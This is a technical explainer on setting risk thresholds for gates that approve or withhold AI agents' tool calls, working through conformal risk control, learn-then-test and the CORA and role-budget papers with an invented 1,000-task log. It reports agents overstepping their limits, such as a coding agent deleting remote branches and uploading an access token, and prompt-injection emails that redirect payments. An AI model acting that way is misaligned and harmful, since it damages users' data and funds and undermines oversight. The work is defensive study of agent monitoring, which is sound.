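# Choosing approval thresholds for AI agent actions that bound harm and failure at the same time

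## Action gates, approval thresholds and the risks they trade off

An action gate is a rule for whether to execute or withhold each action an AI agent proposes. The agents here are language models connected to tools, which are software functions that send an email, move money, edit a file or run a command. A bank transfer may be impossible to reverse, so developers apply the gate before the tool call.

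*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose user asks it to pay an invoice. The agent reads the amount from an email, and hidden text in the email redirects the payment to a new account, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent then proposes a payment that looks ordinary, and only the account number is wrong. Agents can also propose harmful actions without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents in which the company's coding agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction and uploaded an engineer's access token to a compute cluster.

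A gate sorts such proposals by a risk score s, which estimates how dangerous the action is. The operator sets a threshold λ, and the gate executes the action when s is at most λ. With λ = 0.3, the gate executes a payment that scores 0.12 but not one that scores 0.55. Raising λ lets more actions through. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) built such a gate for agents that operate phone apps. They trained a separate model to score each proposed tap or keystroke between 0 and 1, given the current screen and the user's original goal.

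### What happens to a withheld action

After a gate withholds an action, the simplest policy is to stop, but most systems do more. In CORA, a second model reviews the withheld action and recommends aborting, asking the user to confirm, or having the agent reflect and try again. Rahman and colleagues' gate works field by field, so it can restore a trusted account number in place of a suspicious one and leave the rest of the payment unchanged. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), an agent whose tool call triggers a warning either refuses the task or proposes a revised call, which the guardrail checks again. Claude Code's auto mode tells the agent why an action was denied and lets it look for a safer alternative. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over. If no human is present, the process ends.

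Human review takes time, and reviewers miss many dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers swapped one prompt per session for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated gate blocked 89% of the same commands. The size of the gap may not carry over to other settings, because Anthropic has a product to sell and testers working outside their own codebases had less reason to be careful. The rates below cover only what the gate executes on its own authority, so they exclude losses such as a payment to a thief that the gate withholds but a tired reviewer approves.

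### Six rates

Let Y = 1 if executing the proposed action would do harm, and Y = 0 otherwise. Let D = 1 if the agent would fail the task even if the gate allowed the action. Six rates describe what a gate does when each task consists of one action and withholding that action ends the task.

| Rate | Formula | As λ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Executed-harm rate | H(λ) = P(s ≤ λ and Y = 1) | never falls |
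| Selective harm rate | S(λ) = P(Y = 1, given s ≤ λ) | can move either way |
| Miss rate | M(λ) = P(s ≤ λ, given Y = 1) | never falls |
| Abstention rate | A(λ) = P(s > λ) | never rises |
| False-block rate | B(λ) = P(s > λ, given Y = 0) | never rises |
| Failure rate | F(λ) = P(s > λ or D = 1) | never rises |

The last column assumes a fixed log, where only λ changes and the proposals, scores, labels and outcomes stay the same. Raising λ can then only add actions to the executed set, so five of the six rates move in one direction. Selective harm can move either way because its numerator and denominator can both grow. It falls if the newly executed actions are harmful less often than those the gate already let through. A live agent may respond to a block by proposing a different action, which a fixed log cannot show.

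The three harm rates all count harmful actions that were executed, but divide by different totals. Executed harm equals selective harm times the share of proposed actions that are executed, H = S × (1 − A). *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) uses the same identity for classifiers that may decline to answer, and notes that the joint rate (here, executed harm) rises monotonically as the classifier answers more cases, while the selective rate may not. Executed harm also equals the miss rate times the share of proposed actions that are harmful, H = P(Y = 1) × M.

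Because the totals differ, the same gate can look safe on one rate and unsafe on another. On the harmful-task half of their own benchmark, Feng and colleagues report that 4.37% of all steps were both harmful and executed, and that 5.34% of executed steps were harmful, so the gate would meet a 5% limit on the first rate but exceed it on the second. They also blur the distinction when they tell users that a 1% budget means no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, on average. That describes selective harm, but the formula they calibrate divides by all proposed steps.

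The gap widens when harmful proposals are rare. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% on dangerous actions from real sessions and a false-block rate of 0.4% on ordinary traffic. If one proposal in a thousand were dangerous, the executed-harm rate would be about 0.02% (own calculation; Anthropic does not give the true share). The miss rate measures how well the gate recognises danger, while the executed-harm rate measures how often a proposal ends in harm and so also depends on how common attacks are. Rahman and colleagues make the same point about their violation rate over all fields. In their benchmarks, attacks touch roughly 85% to 94% of the fields in the target role, so that rate is nearly the same as the rate among attacked fields, but the two would differ more in a deployment with fewer attacks.

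A low harm figure also means little without the share of benign actions blocked, since a gate that withholds everything has H = 0 and M = 0. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) reports a result close to this limit. A language model judged 132 short instructions, some benign and some malicious. At one calibrated setting, it missed 1% of the malicious instructions and blocked 78% of the benign ones.

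Besides harm, operators usually care about the failure rate, which includes abstention: F(λ) = A(λ) + P(s ≤ λ and D = 1). A failure limit of 30% is therefore at least as hard to meet as an abstention limit of 30%. No threshold can bring failure below the agent's own error rate with the gate wide open. Ray reran a small agent for 949 episodes per condition on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. Without a gate, the agent completed 25.4% of its tasks, so no threshold could have met a 30% failure limit. The stricter of two gates cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% and lowered task success to 18.0%. Failure rose by only about seven points, although the gate intervened on 78% of calls. This is possible because each episode contains many calls and a blocked call need not end the task. Failure is therefore sure to include abstention only when both rates count the same unit.

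The term "goal achievement rate" in CORA can mislead, because the paper's appendix defines it as the share of steps executed, or 1 − A. This rate was 79.8% on the harmful tasks. The same system completed eight of 20 ordinary phone tasks from another benchmark.

### A log of 1,000 tasks

An invented log of 1,000 independent tasks illustrates the trade-off. The agent proposes one action per task, 200 of the actions are harmful, and withholding an action ends its task. The operator considers five thresholds, from λ1 (strictest) to λ5 (loosest), and limits executed harm to 5% and abstention to 30%. All the percentages are this report's own calculations.

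| | λ1 | λ2 | λ3 | λ4 | λ5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful executed actions | 12 | 22 | 30 | 38 | 52 |
| Withheld actions | 350 | 290 | 262 | 240 | 205 |
| Executed-harm rate | 1.2% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| Abstention rate | 35.0% | 29.0% | 26.2% | 24.0% | 20.5% |
| Selective harm rate | 1.8% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| Miss rate | 6.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 19.0% | 26.0% |
| False-block rate | 20.3% | 14.0% | 11.5% | 9.8% | 7.1% |

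Executed harm never falls as λ grows, so every threshold up to some maximum, here λ4, meets the harm limit. Abstention never rises as λ grows, so every threshold from some minimum upwards, here λ2, meets the abstention limit. The thresholds that meet both limits form an interval, here λ2 to λ4. Tighter limits shrink this interval. If abstention is capped at 25%, only λ4 meets both limits. If it is capped at 22%, the abstention limit requires at least λ5 while the harm limit still allows at most λ4, so no threshold meets both, and the operator needs a better score or looser limits.

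CORA's published threshold sweep shows the same tradeoff on real scores. When Feng and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 on 1,075 held-out cases, executed harm rose from 0.56% to 1.86% and the share of withheld steps fell from 14.23% to 10.98%.

### From observed rates to guarantees

If the risk score were a true probability of harm, an operator could set λ from costs alone, without any log. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows how for an agent that either acts on its own prediction or hands the case to a person. Restated in terms of risk, the result is that the agent should act when its probability of being wrong is at most the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as a review, λ = 0.25. The rule requires accurate probabilities, which the eight language models tested in the paper did not provide. The models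 overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. One model's average self-estimate was within two points of its actual accuracy only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

To choose the threshold, the operator needs a calibration set, which is a collection of past proposals, each with its score and a label for whether executing it would have done harm. This set has to stay separate from the data used to train the scoring model, because the model's scores tend to be more accurate on its training examples than on new ones. Feng and colleagues use three disjoint sets for training, choosing the threshold and evaluation, and split them by whole tasks so that near-copies of a case cannot end up in different sets.

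An assumption called exchangeability connects these past cases to the next one. It means that reordering the calibration and deployment cases would not change their joint probability. If someone saw the 1,000 logged payments and tomorrow's payment without their order, each of the 1,001 would be equally likely to be tomorrow's. Exchangeability is a weaker requirement than independent draws from one distribution, because draws without replacement from a fixed pool also satisfy it but are not independent. It fails if the company adds a new payment tool tonight, or if attackers change their wording after studying the gate. Several fields from one agent run can also be correlated, and Rahman and colleagues warn that counting each field as a separate case may overstate how much data one has.

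The assumption does not require the score to be good. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines a risk as the expected loss on a new test point, and describes procedures that keep it within a limit however poor the underlying model is. With a poor score, the operator gets more abstentions or finds no acceptable threshold.

Within a limit in what sense, though? The chosen threshold, written λ̂, depends on which cases happened to be in the calibration set, so its true risk R(λ̂) varies from one calibration set to the next. Control in expectation means that the average of that risk stays within the limit α:

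E[R(λ̂)] ≤ α.

This is the guarantee of conformal risk control, a method that works with losses that move in one direction with the threshold. High-probability control means that a single calibration rarely goes wrong:

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) aim for this second kind in *Learn then Test*. They assume independent draws from one distribution, and their procedure returns nothing when no setting qualifies. In the running log, δ is 10%, so the operator wants both limits to hold together in at least nine out of ten calibrations.

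Neither the average guarantee nor the high-probability guarantee implies the other. Suppose a procedure yields a threshold with 2% true harm in six calibrations out of ten and 9% in the other four. The average is 4.8%, within a 5% limit, but four operators in ten run a gate whose harm is well above it. Now suppose the true harm is 4.9% nine times in ten and 30% the tenth time. The high-probability guarantee holds at δ = 10%, but the average is 7.4%, above the limit (own calculations).

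In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated a tumour-segmentation model on 1,000 images with a limit of 0.1 on the share of tumour pixels missed, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the data. The measured risk averaged 0.0987, within the limit, but its standard deviation was 0.0114, so many single splits must have exceeded 0.1. Some of this spread is noise from the 781 images used to measure the risk, but an operator who calibrates once and then deploys still has reason to care about it.

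Choosing the best threshold whose observed rates in the log meet both limits provides neither guarantee. Suppose an operator wants as much automation as the harm limit permits and picks the largest λ, on a fine grid, whose observed executed harm is at most 5%. Let λ* be the threshold at which the true rate is exactly 5%. In a log of 1,000 cases, the observed count of executed harms at λ* is 50 or fewer about 54% of the time (own calculation from the binomial distribution). Whenever that happens, λ* passes and the operator moves on to a looser threshold. More than half of such operators therefore end up over the limit, while δ allows only one in ten. This happens because the rule favors thresholds near the boundary where the observed harm rate is, by chance, lower than the true rate.

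A cautious operator, who wants the least harm within the abstention limit, has the same problem. They would choose λ2, with 2.2% observed harm and 29.0% abstention. But a gate with a true abstention rate of 30%, exactly at the limit, would withhold 290 actions or fewer in about one log in four (own calculation). If λ2's true rate were slightly above 30%, it would be unacceptable but would still show 29.0% abstention or less about as often.

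## Conformal risk control: bounding averages with one or more thresholds

Conformal risk control corrects the naive choice by adding one imaginary case to the log, a harmful action that the gate executed, and requiring the threshold to meet the limit on the enlarged log. One extra case is a small change to a log of 1,000, but it is enough to keep the true risk within the limit on average.

Each calibration case i gets a loss L_i(λ) between 0 and 1 that never falls as λ grows. For executed harm, the loss is 1 if s_i ≤ λ and Y_i = 1, and 0 otherwise. Given n calibration cases and a limit α, the operator takes the largest λ for which

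(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If no threshold qualifies, the gate withholds everything, which does no harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the rule for losses that fall as the threshold rises, so this version reverses the direction.

The added 1 sets a minimum size for the log. Even if no logged action did harm, the left-hand side is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% limit needs at least 19 cases and a 0.1% limit at least 999 (own calculations).

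### Why the average stays within the limit

The proof compares the chosen threshold λ̂ with one that nobody could compute in practice, because it also uses the next case.

1. Suppose someone could see the new case's loss as well. Let λ′ be the largest threshold at which the average loss of all n + 1 cases is at most α.
2. The new case's loss is at most 1. Any threshold that passes the operator's test therefore also keeps the average over all n + 1 cases within α, so λ̂ cannot be larger than λ′.
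3. The loss never falls as λ grows, so the new case's loss at λ̂ is at most its loss at λ′.
4. λ′ depends on the n + 1 cases but not on their order. Under exchangeability, each of them is equally likely to be the new one. The new case's expected loss at λ′ is therefore the average loss of all n + 1 cases at λ′, which is at most α.
5. This holds for every possible collection of n + 1 cases, so it also holds on average over collections: E[L_{n+1}(λ̂)] ≤ α.

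If the threshold can take any value in a continuous range, there may be no largest qualifying threshold. Executed harm jumps when the threshold reaches a harmful action's score, so every threshold just below that score can qualify while the score itself does not. A finite grid, like the five thresholds in the running log, avoids this problem.

The proof in CORA's appendix leaves out λ′. Feng and colleagues bound the average loss of all n + 1 cases at λ̂ and then treat the new case as equally likely to be any of them. But λ̂ depends on the calibration cases and not on the new one, so the cases are not interchangeable at that threshold. The proof also never uses the fact that the loss rises with λ. If the proof were valid, it would cover losses that both rise and fall as λ increases, for which the result is false. CORA's conclusion still holds because its loss rises with λ, so the five steps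 above apply.

The rule keeps the average risk only slightly below the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent draws and losses without jumps at predictable thresholds, the average risk is at least α − 2/(n + 1). With 1,000 cases and a 5% limit, it is between 4.8% and 5%. In one of their tests, on image classification with 30,000 calibration images and a limit of 0.05, the measured risk averaged 0.0499 over 1,000 random splits.

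However, when the average is close to the limit, many individual operators still exceed it. In the earlier fine-grid example, about 48% of operators exceed 5% under the corrected rule, compared with 54% under the naive rule (own calculation).

### Harm and abstention on one log

With 1,000 cases and a 5% limit, the log may contain at most 49 executed harms. λ4 has 38, which gives 39/1,001 = 3.9%, while λ5 has 52, which gives 53/1,001 = 5.3%. λ4 is therefore the choice under the harm limit.

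If an operator has several harm limits, they can calibrate a threshold for each and deploy the smallest. For example, they might limit executed harm to 5% overall and fraudulent payments to 1%. Lowering the threshold reduces both losses, so both averages stay within their limits. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for any number of limits, with no need to adjust the calibration for how many there are.

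A stricter threshold increases abstention, so the operator reverses the rule for this loss. The loss is 1 if s_i > λ and 0 otherwise, and the operator takes the smallest λ for which (withheld actions + 1)/(n + 1) is at most 30%. This allows at most 299 of the logged actions to be withheld. λ1 withholds 350, which is too many. λ2 withholds 290, which gives 291/1,001 = 29.1%, so λ2 is the smallest threshold that meets the abstention limit.

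The harm limit selects a threshold λ_H, and the abstention limit selects a threshold λ_A. If λ_A ≤ λ_H on every calibration draw and the operator always deploys a threshold between them, both average bounds hold, because the deployed threshold never causes more harm than λ_H or more abstention than λ_A. The operator can choose within this interval in any way, even after looking at the data. On this log, the options are λ2, λ3 and λ4.

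However, the condition has to hold for every log that could be drawn, not only the one at hand. Suppose the operator lowers the abstention limit to 25% and the log's observed rates are the true ones, so that λ4's true rates meet both limits. Even then, no threshold would pass both tests in about 17% of fresh logs, mostly because λ4 would withhold more than 249 actions by chance (approximate own calculation).

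On such a draw, λ_H is stricter than λ_A, and no threshold satisfies both. The two rules also have opposite fallbacks, since withholding everything is safe for harm and executing everything is safe for abstention. If the operator withholds everything on these draws, the harm bound still holds but the abstention bound does not. Abstention is then 100% in 17% of draws and at least 20.5% (the rate at λ5) in the rest, so it averages at least 34% (own calculation), well above the 25% limit.

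An operator who deploys only when the interval is non-empty also cannot claim the average guarantee for those deployments, because the guarantee averages over all draws, including those where the gate withheld everything. Suppose an operator has a single candidate threshold with a true harm rate of 6%. It passes the 5% test in about 8% of logs of 1,000. Harm averaged over all logs is about 0.5%, but every operator who deploys the threshold has a 6% harm rate (own calculations). In general, harm averaged over deployments can be as high as α divided by the share of draws that lead to deployment. Learn-then-test, by contrast, allows for refusal from the start.

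A limit on failure is harder to guarantee than one on abstention. The theorem requires some threshold at which every case has a loss of at most α. Approving every action meets this requirement for abstention, but no threshold meets it for failure if the agent would get a task wrong anyway, because that task has a loss of 1 at every threshold. The bound on average failure then becomes α plus the probability that the agent's own errors exceed the limit among the n + 1 cases (own derivation). With a 30% limit, this extra term is negligible for an agent that fails 10% of its tasks, but makes the bound useless for one that fails 40%.

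### CORA: a calibrated gate for phone agents

CORA applies the harm part of this procedure to single steps on a phone, using the executed-harm loss and the rule given above. To train the scoring model, Feng and colleagues ran fixed agents in a simulated phone environment and labelled each proposed step. They oversampled harmful steps to make up about half of the training data.

For the main test they wrote a separate benchmark, Phone-Harm. It has 150 harmful tasks across 29 apps and 150 benign ones. The harmful tasks divide equally into requests that are themselves abusive, prompt injections, and mistakes by the agent on an innocent request. The comparison systems are four agents without a gate (the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 entries are the small versions, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) and three simple safeguards added to one of them, AutoGLM. The results on the harmful tasks were:

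| System | Executed-harm rate | Steps executed | Selective harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.40% | 37.50% | 0.34% |
| Gemini 3 | 0.84% | 43.33% | 0.58% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 5.73% | 54.55% | 11.82% |
| AutoGLM | 3.58% | 44.44% | 6.42% |
| AutoGLM with a safety prompt | 4.30% | 45.45% | 7.51% |
| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 24.37% | 47.47% | 22.59% |
| AutoGLM with a model as critic | 4.30% | 46.46% | 7.97% |
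| CORA | 4.37% | 79.80% | 5.34% |

CORA executed far more steps than any other system. It did not reduce executed harm relative to AutoGLM without a gate, whose executed harm was 3.58%, but a smaller share of the steps CORA executed were harmful.

Even this comparison is unreliable, because some of the figures are inconsistent. Selective harm can never be lower than executed harm, since H = S × (1 − A), but it is lower in the rows for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and the keyword rules. The keyword rules also raised executed harm from 3.58% to 24.37%, although a rule that only blocks actions cannot increase harm on a fixed set of proposals. Either the agents proposed different actions in different runs, or the runs were scored differently.

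Phone-Harm also does not test the conformal guarantee. Feng and colleagues deliberately kept its tasks separate from the process that generated the calibration data, so the two sets are not exchangeable. A result under 5% on Phone-Harm is encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

A closer test used 1,075 held-out cases and a 5% limit. Calibration set λ to 0.952. At that threshold, the gate executed 89.95% of steps and executed harm was 2.42%. This is within the limit but lower than the theory suggests, because average harm should be close to 5% if the calibration and held-out cases were exchangeable and the scores were spread smoothly. Perhaps the held-out cases were safer, or many scores clustered at the same values.

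Another experiment tested the model that reviews withheld actions, using the same threshold and a held-out set of the same size. Executed harm rose to 5.67%, which is over the limit, with 93.30% of steps executed. Feng and colleagues do not explain the difference. The reviewing model may have let some withheld actions through, which the calibration would not have counted.

The experiments also show how calibration compensates for a worse score. CORA's scoring model normally treats text on the screen as untrusted evidence, not as instructions. When Feng and colleagues turned this protection off, calibration lowered the threshold from 0.952 to 0.378 and executed harm was 4.19%, still within the limit.

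There is less evidence about task success. Of the 20 ordinary phone tasks mentioned earlier, CORA completed eight, AutoGLM alone completed six, and GPT-5 completed 11. The two-task difference between CORA and AutoGLM could easily be chance. On MobileRisk, a public benchmark, CORA caught 76% of the harmful cases and AutoGLM caught 44%, but CORA also flagged more of the safe cases (54% versus 26%).

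### Separate budgets for the arguments of a tool call

CORA's loss covers a whole action, but a payment call has separate fields for the recipient, amount and message, which are not equally dangerous. Rahman and colleagues sort fields into roles, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command and content, and calibrate each role separately. A field counts as violated when untrusted text has changed its value against the user's intent.

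Suppose the operator limits violations to a share α of all fields, and role r makes up a share p_r of them. Let V(r) be the share of role-r fields that are both violated and allowed. Role r contributes p_r × V(r) to the total violation rate, so capping the total at α guarantees only that V(r) ≤ α/p_r. About 12% of fields in Rahman and colleagues' data are targets, so a 1% limit on all fields permits violations in up to about 8% of target fields. On one benchmark, InjecAgent, calibrating to a 10% limit on all fields gave an overall violation rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

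An operator could make even the worst case safe by keeping the total to at most α × p_r, or 0.12% for a 1% limit on targets. Rahman and colleagues prove that a gate calibrated only on totals cannot do better. Two deployments can have the same scores and the same number of violated fields, even if the violated fields are all email bodies in the first and all payment recipients in the second. A gate that uses only scores and totals behaves identically in both. To protect the recipients in the second, it has to keep the total within the same limit, and it then blocks just as much in the first, where no recipient was at risk.

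The remedy is to run the conformal rule separately for each role r, using that role's limit α(r) and its n_r calibration fields, so that each role gets its own threshold. The smallest limit that a role can support is 1/(n_r + 1), for the same reason that a 5% limit needs 19 cases. Each model had between 145 and 531 target fields, which supports limits of 0.7% down to 0.2%. Credential fields numbered at most 22, and their smallest supportable limit averaged between 6.7% and 63.6% depending on the model, so a separate 1% guarantee for credentials was impossible.

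Rahman and colleagues instead pooled credentials with targets and commands. The pooled group has enough data for a 1% guarantee, but the original problem remains on a smaller scale, because the guarantee covers the group as a whole and its few credentials could still have a high violation rate. The researchers observed no credential violations, which they describe as an empirical result, not a certificate.

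In a comparison with a 1% limit on target violations, four ways of calibrating a single threshold either exceeded the limit, with violations as high as 21.2%, or, in one case, cut task success to 0.4%. Role-specific thresholds kept violations between 0.0% and 0.3% across six models, with task success of 9.4% to 14.9%. The score was computed using the attacker's text, which a real gate would not have.

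Attacks succeeded in 39.7% of attacked runs without a defence, and in none with role-specific thresholds on a score that a real gate could use. Those thresholds reduced task success from 35.1% to 9.9% when the gate rejected flagged calls, and to 25.2% when it restored trusted values. A simpler defence with fixed thresholds let 2.1% of attacks through, with task success at 27.2% when the gate rejected calls and 32.3% when it restored values. All these figures come from replays of recorded runs, not from live agents.

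The gate blocks legitimate values partly because the samples are small. With 145 target fields, a 1% limit permits no violated fields among those the gate allows, and with 531 it permits four (own calculation). The threshold must therefore be below nearly every violated field's score, and in benchmarks where most target fields are under attack, many legitimate values also score above it.

The operator can also calibrate only on attacked fields. The rule then bounds the share of those fields that the gate wrongly allows, however common attacks are in deployment. On the running log, calibrating only on the 200 harmful proposals bounds the miss rate in the same way. λ4 executes 38 of them, and (38 + 1)/(200 + 1) = 19.4%, so λ4 satisfies a 20% limit on the average miss rate.

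### Several thresholds in sequence

Role budgets are simple to calibrate because each role's loss depends only on its own threshold. Thresholds interact, however, when a system checks several scores in turn. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies such sequences for filtering the output of generative models. An action gate built this way might first refuse any action whose danger score S1 exceeds λ1. For the remaining actions, it might ask the user when an uncertainty score S2 exceeds λ2 and otherwise execute the action.

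Each intervention has a cost, V_1 for refusing and V_2 for asking, and the loss counts a cost only when that intervention occurs:

- L_1 = V_1 if S1 > λ1, and 0 otherwise.
- L_2 = V_2 if S1 ≤ λ1 and S2 > λ2, and 0 otherwise.

The operator sets budgets β1 and β2 for the average losses. If both costs are 1, these budgets cap the share of actions refused and the share sent to the user. Within the budgets, the method looks for thresholds that minimise the average cost of what passes every check. For an approval gate, that cost could be the harm from executed actions. The method sets no limit on this harm, so an operator who needs one would have to check it separately.

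With a single check, the procedure is the abstention rule from the running log, with the largest possible loss in place of the added 1. A second check makes the thresholds harder to set because L_2 depends on both. It rises with λ1, since a looser first check sends more actions on to the second, and falls with λ2. Joshi and colleagues show that setting λ1 so that the observed loss meets its budget, and then setting λ2 the same way with λ1 fixed, can leave the true risks arbitrarily large, whatever the budgets. They call this straightforward procedure MultiRisk-Base.

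Adding the imaginary case at each stage does not by itself rescue the proof. The first threshold depends on the calibration cases but not on the new one, whereas step 4 of the earlier argument needs a threshold that treats all n + 1 cases alike. The full method, MultiRisk, gets around this by calculating λ2 as if λ1 were slightly looser than it is:

1. Calculate λ̂1 from the budget β1, as with a single check.
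2. Calculate a looser value, λ1⁺, from the tightened budget β1 − δ1, where δ1 is the largest possible cost minus the smallest, divided by n + 1.
3. Calculate λ̂2 from the budget β2 by the same rule, using λ1⁺ for the first check.
4. Deploy λ̂1 and λ̂2, and discard λ1⁺.

The proof uses a threshold between λ̂1 and λ1⁺ that does depend on all n + 1 cases in the same way, so exchangeability bounds the average of L_2 at that threshold. With the stricter λ̂1 deployed, fewer actions reach the second check, which can only lower L_2. Calculating λ̂2 with the looser λ1⁺ makes λ̂2 larger, which also lowers L_2. The average of L_2 therefore stays within β2.

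The published δ1 is zero when the cost is constant, which is too small because an action that passes the first check has a loss of 0, not the smallest cost. For example, with calibration scores of 1, 2 and 3, a new score of 0, a cost of 1 and a budget of one half, the rule gives λ̂1 = 2. The threshold that treats all four cases alike is 1, but the proof requires it to lie above λ̂1. This is a gap in the proof and does not show that the bound fails. Entering 0 as the smallest cost closes the gap (own derivation). The effect on refusals is small. With 1,000 cases, a cost of 1 and a 30% budget, λ̂1 allows up to 299 refusals among the logged actions and λ1⁺ allows up to 298.

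Further checks follow the same pattern. For a third check, the method calculates even looser versions of the first two thresholds, using budgets tightened by another δ each time. Adding a check at the end never changes the thresholds for earlier checks.

Joshi and colleagues tested both versions on a text-filtering task built from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, where the aim was to give helpful responses within two safety limits and one limit on uncertainty. The scores came from a language model acting as a judge and from a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. MultiRisk kept each risk close to its target, and both versions controlled the risks while achieving a better objective than the alternatives. The simple version did well without a guarantee, which fits Joshi and colleagues' view that it is adequate when the calibration set is large. The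 experiment did not include attacks on an agent, and filtering a response does not change what a model tries next.

### Losses that rise and fall

All these methods need each loss to change in a known direction as each threshold increases. Selective harm does not, as the first section explained. The same is true of a combined loss, such as half of executed harm plus half of abstention, which an operator might use to combine both limits into one.

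For losses like these, step 3 of the proof fails. λ̂ is still no larger than λ′, but the new case's loss may be higher at the smaller threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how far the risk can exceed the limit, using losses that behave like independent coin flips at each threshold. Suppose 1,000 thresholds all have a true risk of 20%, the limit is 10%, and the log has 100 cases. Each threshold has a 0.23% chance of passing the test, but the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. The average risk is then about 18% (own calculation).

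Angelopoulos and colleagues propose a repair that replaces each case's loss at λ with its worst value at λ or any stricter threshold. The new loss never falls as λ grows, so the original guarantee applies. The repair is useful only if the original loss was nearly monotone. It is useless for the combined loss because the strictest threshold withholds every action, so every case has a worst loss of at least one half and no limit below 50% can be met. They also describe a milder version that applies the same operation to the average loss instead of to each case, but they prove only that it works as the log grows without bound.

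Two other repairs keep the original loss and accept a looser limit. One relies on algorithmic stability, which means that removing a single case from the data hardly changes the result. Take any selection rule that ignores the order of the cases and always meets the limit on the data it receives. If it could use all n + 1 cases, exchangeability would bound the new case's expected loss by α. In practice it uses only n. If leaving out the new case raises the expected loss on that case by at most β, then

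E[L_{n+1}(λ̂)] ≤ α + β.

This holds for any shape of loss (own derivation). The operator can compensate by aiming for α − β, but first has to show that β is small. In the coin-flip example, β is at least eight percentage points, because adding or removing one case can change the chosen threshold to an unrelated one.

The other repair limits the number of thresholds. Suppose the calibration cases are independent and the operator picks from a grid of m thresholds, always one whose observed average loss is at most α. The true risk can exceed the observed one only by as much as the largest error on the grid. A standard inequality bounds the average of that error, which gives

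E[R(λ̂)] ≤ α + √(ln m / 2n).

The excess grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds, but it shrinks slowly as the number of logged cases grows. With 1,000 cases, it is 2.8 percentage points for five thresholds and 5.9 for a thousand (own calculations). On the running log, an operator who used this bound for the 5% harm limit would have to keep observed harm at or below 2.16%. λ2 just misses at 2.2%, so only λ1 qualifies, but λ1 breaks the abstention limit. The monotone rule allowed λ4 on the same data.

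## Learn-then-test: certifying a threshold against two limits at once

Learn-then-test limits the chance that a single calibration yields a bad threshold, and it can do so for several risks together. Developers first train the scoring model (the "learn" step) and then test candidate thresholds on separate data. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat every threshold as unacceptable until the calibration data give strong evidence to the contrary. For a gate with a harm limit and an abstention limit, the procedure has five steps:

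1. Fix a grid of thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each threshold λ, state the null hypothesis that at least one risk exceeds its limit at λ.
3. Compute a p-value for each risk at λ and keep the larger one.
4. Decide which null hypotheses to reject, using a rule that holds the family-wise error rate to δ. Rejecting the null hypothesis for λ certifies λ.
5. Deploy any certified threshold, or refuse if there are none.

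The family-wise error rate is the probability of certifying at least one unacceptable threshold. Unlike conformal risk control, the procedure allows losses to both rise and fall as λ increases, but it requires independent calibration cases, not just exchangeable ones.

### Turning counts into p-values

A p-value is a number between 0 and 1 that is rarely small when the null hypothesis is true. Formally, if λ is unacceptable, then P(p ≤ u) ≤ u for every u. An unacceptable threshold therefore gets a p-value of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of logs.

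When each case has a loss of 0 or 1, the p-value comes straight from the binomial distribution. If k of n cases have a loss of 1 and the limit is α,

p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k).

At λ4, the running log has 38 executed harms in 1,000 tasks. A gate with a true executed-harm rate of exactly 5% would show 38 or fewer in about 4.3% of logs, so p = 0.043. A gate with a higher true rate would show so few even less often. The same formula with α = 30% gives the p-value for abstention. The results for all five thresholds are (own calculations):

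| | λ1 | λ2 | λ3 | λ4 | λ5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm p-value | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.0013 | 0.043 | 0.65 |
| Abstention p-value | >0.999 | 0.26 | 0.0044 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Larger p-value | >0.999 | 0.26 | 0.0044 | 0.043 | 0.65 |

The log gives strong evidence that λ1 and λ2 meet the harm limit, but not that they meet the abstention limit. For λ5, the evidence is strong for the abstention limit but not for the harm limit. The larger p-value is valid for the combined null hypothesis because an unacceptable threshold breaks at least one limit, and the p-value for that limit is rarely small.

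Some losses are fractions, such as the share of a payment that goes to the wrong account. The exact binomial formula does not cover these. For any loss between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value, which takes the smaller of two bounds:

p = min{ exp(−n · h(min(R̂, α), α)), e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉) },

where R̂ is the average loss in the log, ⌈nR̂⌉ is nR̂ rounded up, e is about 2.718, and h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The right-hand bound is the binomial p-value multiplied by e, which is the price of allowing fractional losses.

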